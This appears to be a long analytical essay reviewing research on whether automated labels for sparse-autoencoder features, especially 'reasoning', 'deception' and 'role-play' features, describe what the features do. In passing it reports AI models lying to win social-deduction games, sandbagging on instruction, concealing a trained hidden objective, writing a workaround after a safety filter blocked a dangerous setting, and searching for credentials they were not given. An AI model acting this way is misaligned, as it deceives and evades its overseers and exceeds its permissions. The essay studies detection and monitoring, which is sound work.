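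Guo and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was biased towards classifying features as semantic. Two graduate students in computational linguistics independently sorted 100 features from each of GPT-4's categories. They moved 7 of the 100 semantic features (7%) to the lexical or syntactic categories, and 8 of the 200 lexical and syntactic features (4%) to the semantic one. This difference suggests at most a slight bias. Claude 3 Opus also agreed closely with GPT-4 when it sorted 200 of the features, although the researchers acknowledge that two language models could share a bias.

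Grindrod prints a random sample of 25 labels for features of Gemma 2 2B, five from each of five layers. Three or four of them, all from the three later layers, mention emotion, attention or inner experience, such as "expressions of strong emotions and pleas for help or boundaries". Most of the others are about things like roofs, air conditioning and legal citations, and 12 of the 25 begin with "references to" or "terms related to". Four out of 25 is 16%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 35%.

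These figures would be unsurprising even if explainers had no preference for psychological words, because people write a great deal about feelings and intentions. Sometimes the psychological word is correct. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models represent abstract concepts, researchers selected a feature because its activity correlated with an "internal" dimension of meaning (r = 0.647). The feature already had the automated label "Emotional and motivational states across positive and negative affect". When the researchers steered with it, the model listed many more internal properties of concepts but few more of other kinds. They chose the feature without relying on its label, so the match is evidence that the label is accurate, at least if it is read as describing the feature's topic or effect.

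A proper test would give several explainers the same texts for the same features and count how often each used a word from a fixed list of psychological terms. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* gave Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini identical texts but compared their scores, not their vocabulary. The test should also include labels written by people, because explainers might have learned a preference for psychological words from humans. EleutherAI reported in 2024 that explanations by language models were similar to those by people.

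Counting words would still not be enough, because researchers would also need to know which kind of label is right for each feature. Only a difference between the error rates in the two directions would be evidence that the explainer is biased. Suppose the plainer label is right for 300 features and the explainer gives 60 of them the psychological one, while the psychological label is right for 100 features and the explainer gives 20 of them the plainer one. The explainer makes three times as many mistakes towards psychology, but its error rate is 20% in both directions, so it is not biased towards either kind of label.

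## Features named for reasoning that respond to particular words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for features that track reasoning regardless of wording and found none. The features they examined responded instead to particular wording, such as the phrase "First, I need to". They chose these features by comparing activations on reasoning text and ordinary text, not by starting from automated labels, so the study does not show that explainers prefer psychological words. It concerns an earlier step, in which researchers call features "reasoning features" because they are more active on reasoning text.

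### Choosing the candidates

The study counts a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text
- it is not active on other text merely because that text contains words common in reasoning, such as "therefore"
- it stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic

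The reasoning text came from two collections, one of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and one of step-by-step answers to general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 passages from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of the difference between two groups:

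d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, then d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For each configuration (a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning collection), the 100 highest-ranked features became the candidates. In the main experiments, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

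These differences are real, but the candidates did not detect reasoning very well. In one configuration of Gemma 3 4B, a typical candidate was more active on a random reasoning passage than on a random ordinary one only about two-thirds of the time. In the Gemma 3 models, the two collections also shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features. A feature for reasoning in general should rank highly for both, so many candidates probably reflected the subject or style of one collection.

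The subject models read these passages without solving the problems in them. Even a feature that met all three criteria would therefore be evidence only that "reasoning" describes the topic of the text, not the state of the model.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether particular words were enough to activate a candidate feature. They found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning text and inserted three of them into ordinary passages, for example at the start or in place of random words. They also tried sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually came before them. For each feature they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, calculated d again, and kept the largest value from eight methods of insertion.

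| Classification | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of at least 0.05 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after the insertion across 22 configurations. That range fits the 14 main configurations, but the share was 43% to 96% in the other eight, which cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features. These figures include weak effects. The share of candidates with large effects was 23% to 66% in the main configurations and at most 8% in the two older Gemma 2 models. Keeping the best of eight methods makes finding an effect more likely, but with 500 passages in each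 group, chance alone would rarely produce an effect size (d) of 0.2.

Inserting the words into ordinary text could activate a feature about as strongly as reasoning text does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, it raised the candidate features' average activation from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the words reproduced the strongest activations better than the typical ones. Context seldom seemed to matter, since for about 70% of the features in that configuration, the most effective method was to put the three tokens at the start of the text.

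### Counterexamples and the descriptions that followed

About a quarter of the candidate features hardly responded to inserted tokens. For each of these, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to propose and test a description, based on the feature's top tokens and several strongly activating passages with their activations. Gemini wrote ordinary text that fitted the description, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to keep their meaning but avoid the described pattern. The researchers then ran both kinds of text through the subject model. An ordinary text counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded 50% of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%. The procedure stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then wrote a final description and decided whether the feature was genuine.

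Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features from the other configurations. Unlike OpenAI's revision step, the search also covered texts that activated the feature without containing reasoning. Such texts could show that a label like "reasoning" was too broad or wrong. The search goes further than a detection test with similar inactive texts, because the explainer writes new texts to challenge a particular description.

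Ma and colleagues print the results for 20 features from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. These are some of them, with the descriptions shortened:

| Final description | Ordinary text that activated the feature | Reasoning that did not |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "First, I need to", at the word "I" | Wiping crumbs off a table | Sharing 9 cookies among 3 friends |
| Words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text | Packing china | Working out the time from 10:30 to noon |
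| Formal words for dividing things up, such as "break down" and "categorize" | Notes on a software update | Splitting a big task "into smaller bits" |
| Nouns such as "process", "problem" and "topic" | An editor's comments on a paragraph | Subtracting 27 from 100 by borrowing |

The feature for formal words is perhaps the clearest case. It was inactive when a passage used casual language to describe breaking a problem into parts, and active when a manual used the formal words for something else. Someone who saw only its activating passages could still reasonably label it "breaking a problem into parts".

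The feature for nouns shows how counterexamples can change a label. Its final description mentions that Gemini first thought the feature was about planning. Gemini dropped this hypothesis after finding that the feature was just as active on the same nouns in technical manuals and descriptive writing. If Gemini had stopped after reading the activating passages, as most explainers do, its label would probably have mentioned planning.

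Eight of the 20 final descriptions still use the psychological words "planning" or "intent" for the pattern that the feature detects. One describes the pronoun "I" in the context of "meta-cognitive planning", although a text about baking sourdough also activated that feature. Gemini seems to have used such phrases for a style of writing, but a short label like "meta-cognitive planning" would suggest much more than a style. The study doesn't compare the final descriptions with ordinary labels for the same features, so it can't show how much the counterexamples changed the wording overall.

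Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. In one text that is supposed to contain no reasoning, a prisoner who needs to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return works out how to open the grate. That is practical reasoning, so a feature for planning should respond to it. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One replaced the planning of an answer about the ethics of AI with a plain statement of where the risks lie, so the feature may have been inactive because no reasoning was left. The cases in the table are more convincing because wiping a tabletop involves little reasoning, and the rewritten arithmetic still has its steps.

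Gemini also proposed the descriptions, wrote the counterexamples and made the final decision, so nobody independently checked its judgement that a text contained no reasoning. Ma and colleagues do not report using the procedure on features for simpler subjects, such as cooking. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether a determined search would find counterexamples for almost any feature.

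### Why a sparse autoencoder might keep "wait"

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why sparse autoencoders might learn the words that accompany reasoning instead of the reasoning. They divide a model's activation on reasoning text into a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the content and phrasing:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. Its average squared length is 1, and b sets its size. The autoencoder has one feature for each of the k directions, so it could reproduce h perfectly. But it has to choose activations z₁ to zₖ that minimise

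‖h − Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The two terms are the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The directions are at right angles, so the best solution treats each one separately. It moves every activation towards zero by λ/2, and sets any activation smaller than that to exactly zero. The cue's activation becomes a − λ/2, or zero if a is too small. The theorem puts a limit on how much of the varied part survives, on average:

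E[z₂² + … + zₖ²] ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75. If the varied part is spread over four directions, its typical size in each is 0.5, which is above the threshold of 0.25, and about 42% of its squared size survives. If the same total is spread over 100 directions, its typical size in each is 0.1, so it falls below the threshold in nearly all of them, and the theorem guarantees that at most 1.4% survives. The penalty then removes nearly all of the varied part because it is spread thinly, even though its total size equals the cue's. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

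The argument assumes that only the cue stays the same from one piece of reasoning to another. If a change of plan always added the same direction to the activations, however the text expressed it, that direction would be as stable as "wait", and the autoencoder could keep it too. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) assumes roughly this, that each basic reasoning behaviour corresponds to one direction. The theorem doesn't show which assumption is right. Ma and colleagues present it as a simplified model that motivates their experiments, and it doesn't describe how an autoencoder is trained.

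### Features that respond to both words and reasoning

A feature could respond both to the word "wait" and to a change of plan. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out such mixed features. The results also don't rule out that a model spreads its information about reasoning over many features, or represents it in a way that no single feature could capture. Their classification would exclude many mixed features at the insertion stage, because a feature that responds even weakly to inserted words counts as token-driven. They also tested at most 20 of the remaining features in each configuration, so 116 of the 364 features that remained in the main experiments went untested.

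Perhaps a feature that tracks reasoning should be somewhat sensitive to cues. A reader who sees "wait" in the middle of a solution expects a correction, and a signal that one is likely would help a model predict the text that follows. A feature for an expected change of plan could therefore respond to the word in ordinary text as well. It would also have to respond when the plan changes without the word, so the paraphrases test such a feature better than the insertions do.

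The study includes a small steering experiment, which could have supported reading the labels as descriptions of the features' effects. The researchers added three of the top features, one at a time, to Gemma 3 12B at twice their maximum activation. Accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the number of correct answers went from 8 to 6, 3 and 8. None of the features improved performance, but a strong disturbance of almost any kind could make a model worse at such problems. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

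Other researchers have reported reasoning features with more confidence. Goodfire's *under the hood of a reasoning model* describes features of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 that capture behaviours such as backtracking (abandoning one approach for another). In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues searched a smaller DeepSeek model for features linked to the vocabulary of reasoning. That vocabulary included words such as "wait", "maybe" and "however", according to AIRI, the Moscow institute where several of them work. A search that starts from such words will find features that respond to them, whether or not the features also track reasoning.

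Ma and colleagues used the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues in two of their configurations, and none of the 40 features they examined closely there passed. They chose those features by their own method, so this doesn't directly test the features that Galichin and colleagues described. Neither Goodfire nor the AIRI group seems to have published a reply.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept the criticism of ordinary sparse autoencoders and respond by giving the autoencoder activations averaged over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of a single token's activations. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a related method that encodes a whole reasoning step together with the steps before it.

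Wang and colleagues chose one feature for backtracking in each autoencoder and set its threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it. They then had a language model write 100 passages in which somebody changes a plan, but which contain no cue words such as "wait". The feature from one passage-level autoencoder detected 66% of these passages. The features from two token-level autoencoders each detected under 5%, about as often as the threshold allows for ordinary text. This suggests that Qwen3.5-9B represents something about backtracking beyond the cue words, and that ordinary token-level sparse autoencoders do not isolate it in one feature.

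The test was particularly hard for the token-level features because the new passages left out the words those features had responded to. Results were also less impressive across all five kinds of reasoning in the study, which include planning and cause and effect. One measure averages the share of cue-free reasoning a feature detects and the share of misleading texts it ignores, so a feature that was never active would score 50%. An ordinary autoencoder scored 46.6%, and three versions of another passage-level autoencoder scored between 59% and 64%.

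The same study gives a rough estimate of how often ordinary features represent ideas. A language model looked at ten activating passages for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. It passed a feature if at least six of the passages shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. Only 17.2% of the features from an ordinary autoencoder passed, compared with 34.8% from the passage-level one. But Wang and colleagues asked the model that labeled their features for a topic, style or "intent" and told it not to look for a trigger token. A model following these instructions could not have written "the word 'wait'", even if that was the right label.

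### The same content in other words, languages and scripts

A search for counterexamples can show that some paraphrases stop a feature from activating, but it can't show how often an ordinary paraphrase would do so. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured that rate for automated labels that make a claim about content, such as "diseases and conditions" or "political leaders".

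The study used 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, each in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked and corrected the results.

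Karne took features of Gemma 3 27B that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. This was evidence that the features responded to something in the meaning, since the two sentences differ in language, script and wording. Claude Sonnet had labelled the features from their activating texts, and another model removed those whose labels described particular tokens, scripts or languages. The miss rate is the share of cases in which a remaining feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence:

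| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The features were inactive on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences, so they carried information about content. Ordinary rewording in English made them miss only 7% to 15% of cases, whereas a deliberate search can make them fail completely. In layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Part of this gap arises because only features active in both English and Russian were selected. The selection can't explain the difference between the two Serbian scripts, which grew from almost nothing in layer 16 to a ratio of 1.35 in layer 53. Karne suggests that the features work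 best on the kinds of text most common in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four.

In some misses, the labelled concept is absent from the sentence, so the feature did not fail to recognise it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of them, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The label doesn't explain the activity in English, so it gave no reason to expect activity in Serbian.

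Karne gives the hypothetical example of somebody trusting the label "deception" too much when monitoring a model in several languages. Sentences from news and travel guides would seldom test such a label, but a monitor based on a deception feature could work in English and miss the same lie in Serbian.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that a label about meaning is a good guide to how widely a feature applies. All the features in the pool had already been active on the same content in English and Russian. In layer 31, those with labels about meaning missed 20.4% of cases in Latin-script Serbian, compared with 20.5% for the whole pool, which also included features with labels about particular tokens or scripts. Knowing that a feature's label was about meaning therefore did almost nothing to help predict whether it would also be active in Latin-script Serbian.

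## Features named for deception, tested on models that lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with "deception" in their labels could be used to catch models lying to win a game. Most of the features were inactive during the lies, and steering them did not stop the lying. This was a pilot study with no computing budget, and much of its evidence is anecdotal. A July 2026 study reports that steering features with labels like "secret" worked very well, but it counted any failure to reveal a hidden word as deception.

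### A game that rewards lying

The researchers based their game, Secret Agenda, on the board game *Secret Hitler*. In their version, the Fascist Leader wins immediately if elected president. They gave each model an invented record of five rounds and part of a sixth. In this record, the model was the Fascist Leader and a candidate for president, and two players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying in speeches but included a note that nobody enforced this. Because the model was the Fascist Leader, the researchers could identify a lie by checking which side it claimed to be on.

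All 38 models lied at least once, but the number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and some records disappeared when a hosting platform closed. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 games. All six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once, so the lying didn't depend on political vocabulary. The prompt told models to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues don't claim that the models would lie spontaneously.

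### Inactive features in Gemma 2

The researchers chose features by searching the labels of a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They report that features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

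They give no activation counts, so "most" could mean six examples in ten or nearly all of them. They also don't report a comparison with honest play. The natural comparison would be a game in which the model says the same words, "I am a Liberal", and they are true.

The secrecy feature's activity doesn't show that it detected a lie. The full prompt describes secret loyalties and hidden roles, so a feature for secrecy as a topic should be active whatever the model answers. The prompt also contains the word "deception" several times. A deception feature that was inactive even on the prompt would probably have a bad label, but one that was active on the prompt and inactive during the model's speech could have a good label for a topic. The study doesn't report activity on the prompt and during the model's speech separately, and the researchers' shortened prompt for Gemma may omit some of these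 words.

They also tested the features on some examples from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid from its managers that it had used inside information. Gemma was only reading those lies, so we can't infer from inactive features what happens when Gemma itself lies.

### Steering more than a hundred features

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran the steering tests on Llama 3.3 70B, using the snail-and-slug version of the game and a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. The tool suppresses a feature at −1 and raises it to its maximum at +1. They tried over 100 hand-picked features, including some for deception, identity and scheming. No single deception feature stopped the lying when they turned it down. When they steered the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", the model lied at both −1 and +1. They could stop the model from mentioning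 bananas by steering a banana feature, so the tool worked for at least one ordinary topic.

This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. The researchers don't say how many games they ran per feature, and each output they print is a single response. They say that models of this class normally lie 90% to 100% of the time. If a feature lowered that rate from 95% to 70%, a single game would still usually end in a lie.

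An appendix describes three exceptions, again without trial numbers. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent. Raising the feature labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts that otherwise produced no lies, so at least one label containing "deception" may have been relevant to lying, although it describes the victims. Raising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" to its maximum setting made the model produce guilt-laden admissions that resembled public apologies.

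That label doesn't suggest guilt. The explainer may have described the small words and missed that they came from public apologies, which are a kind of formal declaration. If so, the plain label hides a broader theme, which is the reverse of labelling the word "false" as "deception". The result could also be a fluke, since strong steering of over 100 features is likely to produce some strange text. Even if the effect were repeatable, it would support only an effect reading.

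An experiment on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) shows why such tests need unrelated features for comparison. The LessWrong post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* reports that the same Llama model's accuracy on 1,000 questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 58.6% to 15.6% when it was told to answer as badly as possible. Suppressing a feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" recovered 24.7% of the loss, but suppressing "Random selection probability word problems" recovered 26.3%, and raising a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. All three left accuracy at roughly 25% to 27%, about what random guessing would achieve with four possible answers, so the steering may only have disrupted the model's ability to pick wrong answers on purpose.

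Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict from a label. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests in which Anthropic steered a feature for "unsafe and risky code" in an early version of the model, using a case where the model had searched for login credentials it had not been given. Both lowering and raising the feature reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means when the feature was lowered and more often refused the task as unsafe when it was raised. A feature could therefore represent deception without making the model lie more when researchers raise it.

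### "Secret", "hidden" and "reveal"

A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce the output of one block of a model's layer from the block's input, using only a few active features. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, used existing transcoders for Qwen3-4B, a small model. They wrote 100 prompts that gave the model a random string, told it that the string "needs to stay hidden", and then asked what it was. They classified a response as deceptive unless it revealed the string. By this rule, "I can't tell you that" is deceptive, though most people would call it keeping a secret.

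To find features, the researchers started from prompt words such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential". They traced which features these words influenced on the way to the output and noted those linked to negation, concealment or secrecy. They kept a feature if steering it changed whether the model revealed the string.

The resulting list of "deception features" has 112 entries but only 108 different features, because three appear more than once. One of these is listed as "secret", "secrets/confidentiality" and "secrets and confidentiality". Twenty-nine entries are labeled just "secret". Others include "data privacy", "negation" and several versions of "reveal" and "disclosure", which are closer to the opposite of deception. Only two labels contain the word "deception". One of them, "deception and perception", belongs to a feature in an early layer and may describe words that end in "-ception",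 much as the coffee feature responded to "coff".

In the main test, the researchers steered the ten features that occurred in the most prompts, changing each activation by five times its original value. When they lowered the activations, the model revealed the string in every case where it had withheld it before. When they raised them, the model withheld the string in 21% of cases where it had revealed it, but also revealed it in 50% of cases where it had withheld it. For comparison, they steered 100 random groups of ten other features from the same list, and they report p < 0.001 for the intended change in both directions.

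They then steered two of the ten features, "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", and compared them with the 28 possible pairs of the other eight:

| Steering | Intended change | This pair | Average of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | Withheld to revealed | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Raised | Revealed to withheld | 17.3% | 3.7% |

Lim and colleagues again report p < 0.001 for both rows. The p-values seem to come from counting how many comparison groups did at least as well as the chosen features. With the usual formula, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101 (about 0.01) for 100 groups and 1/29 (about 0.03) for 28 pairs. The chosen features may well have outperformed every comparison group, but the reported p-values are too low.

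A bigger problem is that all the comparison groups came from a list of features that had already changed the model's behaviour in this task, so the tests can't show that secrecy features work better than unrelated ones. The comparison with random groups was also uneven. The strength of the steering depended on a feature's original activation, so steering did nothing to inactive features. Each of the ten chosen features was active in 55 to 95 of the 100 prompts, while the others were active less often and so had fewer chances to have an effect.

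The strongest result has a simple explanation. The instruction to keep the string hidden depends on words such as "hidden", so strongly suppressing the features for those words may have removed the instruction. The model would then just answer the question. This supports reading labels like "secret" as descriptions of what the features do, since the features seem to help the model follow an instruction about secrecy. It gives no reason to call them deception features, a name that came from the researchers rather than the labels.

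### Choosing features without searching for a word

A keyword search can miss useful features as well as return badly labelled ones. A search for "deception" would have found only two entries in the transcoder list. Templeton and colleagues mainly found features in Claude 3 Sonnet by giving the model a relevant prompt, seeing which features were most active, and then using the labels to interpret them. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", one of the five most active features was for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square, which a search for "bridge" could easily miss.

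Researchers can also compare two conditions and choose the features that differ most. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, did this with a question-answering dataset in which the model received an instruction to pretend to be either honest or dishonest. They then tested the top features on a game in which impostors try to kill the crewmates without being caught. The score is the AUROC for telling impostors from crewmates, where 0.5 is chance. These are five of the ten features:

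| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The second result is the best evidence here that a feature labelled for deception can be active when a model is acting deceptively, but the label would not have been enough to identify it. A feature with a similar label, "Contexts involving deception", was usually more active on crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this feature may respond to the analysis of deception, which would make sense because crewmates have to work out who is lying. Steering with the top features either left the impostors' behaviour unchanged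 or made them hallucinate.

These scores measure how well a feature identifies a player's role. Impostors sometimes tell the truth, and their prompts and actions differ from crewmates', so a feature could score well without responding to lies. The researchers acknowledge that their detection methods might work for uninteresting reasons like these.

Comparing conditions can also pick out features that reflect only the wording of the answers. The LessWrong post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares 3,573 pairs of answers, using a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hide an objective. In each pair, one answer conceals the objective and the other admits it. The post reports 43 features that were significantly more active on the concealing answers. One of them is active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on praise such as "That's an excellent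 question" before a change of subject. About half of the second feature's difference in activity also appeared when the original model, without the deceptive training, processed the same answers. Both features could help spot evasive answers from this model, but an honest answer could contain the same phrases.

Anthropic tried to address this problem when it monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview. It used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, then flagged transcripts in which those features were unusually active. It removed groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. In one case it describes, a safety filter had blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script. Several secrecy features were active while the model wrote a workaround, although the text did not mention concealment.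 This suggests that features with such labels can respond to an act even when the text does not name it. However, Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and other internal evidence suggested that the model treated this workaround as legitimate.

### Why a deception feature might be inactive during a lie

The label may correctly describe text about deceit but not the act of deceiving. A successful lie usually looks like an honest statement, so a feature for deception as a topic should be inactive on "I am a Liberal". The low score for "Contexts involving deception" fits this explanation, at least for that feature. The label could also be wrong, in which case the feature would be inactive on many reports of fraud and betrayal too. Testing the feature on new texts about deceit would distinguish these explanations, but DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report such a test.

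The dictionary might also contain no single feature for lying, though the relevant information could still be spread over many features. For Gemma 2 27B, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers using all the sparse-autoencoder features in one layer detected deception about as well as classifiers using the raw activations. That dictionary therefore preserved most of the signal, but not necessarily in any single feature. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) did find individual features that were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction, truthful or deceptive, but these might respond to the instruction itself. Neither result shows what the smaller Gemma dictionary in the Secret Agenda study contained.

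Finally, the model may not have been engaging in strategic deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. They argue that it is unclear whether role-play qualifies, because an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. This objection applies strongly to Secret Agenda, whose prompt tells the model that the other players are simulated. Some models did plan their lies explicitly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the system couldn't verify its claim, so it could lie. This shows that the model planned within the game, but not that it thought there was anyone to deceive. The feature tests used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, which don't write out such reasoning before they answer.

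The Secret Agenda data can't distinguish between these four explanations. They show only that searching labels by keyword was a poor way to find a lie detector for this game, and even that conclusion depends on unreported counts. The Among Us scores come closer to distinguishing between the explanations, because one deception feature was active in the right role and another with a similar label was not, but the scores don't separate lying from being an impostor.

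*Telling FIBS* (2026) could help test whether a feature tracks lying or only the role of a deceiver, because it labels 6,464 statements from Among Us games by the player's role and, separately, by whether the statement was false given what the player knew. A feature that tracks the role should be active even when impostors tell the truth, while one that tracks lying should also be active when crewmates lie. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers produced all 1,616 crewmate lies by replaying the situation with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. A feature for deception as a topic might respond to that instruction, so a fair test would have to remove it from the context before measuring activations on the public statement.

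## Deception and role-play labels in a study of consciousness claims

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be conscious far more often when they suppressed features labelled for deception and role-play than when they amplified them. They suggest that the model may be playing a part when it denies being conscious rather than when it claims to be. The measured effect is large, but this interpretation depends on what six labels mean. In Secret Agenda, researchers could identify a lie by checking the model's assigned role. Nobody can check whether Llama is conscious, so much of the evidence about which answer is honest has to come from the labels.

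### Turning six features up and down

The researchers first tested seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They prompted each model to "Focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state and to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations". The prompt did not mention consciousness. When the researchers then asked about any direct subjective experience, the models reported one in 66% to 100% of trials. In the three control conditions, the models wrote about the Roman Empire, generated ideas about consciousness, or were asked the question without any preparation. Six models almost never reported an experience in these conditions, but Claude 4 Opus reported one in every trial without preparation.

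These reports could be role-play, since the prompt sets up an odd exercise and discourages a model from describing itself as a program. The researchers tested this on Llama, whose features they could access through Goodfire's interface. They gave it the same prompt, let it respond, then asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly. Another language model classified the answers.

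They steered one feature at a time, at 13 settings from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each setting. Berg and colleagues have published the numbers behind the curves. These are the shares of runs in which Llama claimed to be conscious:

| Label | −0.6 | Unsteered | +0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 30% | 10% |
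| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The paper describes the rates under suppression as near ceiling for all six features, but the two most plainly labeled as deception reached only 60% and 70% at the lowest setting. Over the four lowest settings, the three features named for role-play or pretending averaged 88%, and the three named for deception averaged 69%. This grouping is rough and the runs are few, but if the labels are informative here, pretending seems to matter more than deception.

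In a second test, the researchers steered two to four of the features at once, choosing them at random for each trial. Llama claimed to be conscious in 48 of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 8 of 50 with them amplified. The difference has a z-score of 8.06, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The study does not include a comparison with unrelated features, which proved important in the sandbagging experiment. The opposite effects of suppression and amplification do not make up for this, because small pushes in opposite directions along almost any line tend to move a yes-or-no answer in opposite ways. Suppression raised the rate for all six features, which is stronger evidence. If suppressing each feature were independently as likely to raise the rate as to lower it, all six would shift it in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The features therefore probably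 have something relevant in common, but it need not be deception.

### How Goodfire produced the labels

The researchers chose the features by their labels. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*, Berg said there were other candidates, but the team concentrated on six that seemed clearly related to deception and role-play. Berg also called the labelling technique "slightly noisy".

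Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes that technique for a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. For each feature, Goodfire collected texts that activated it across the range of activation strengths and asked Claude what they had in common. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* calls its methods for the larger model "broadly consistent" with the earlier ones, so Claude probably wrote these six labels in much the same way.

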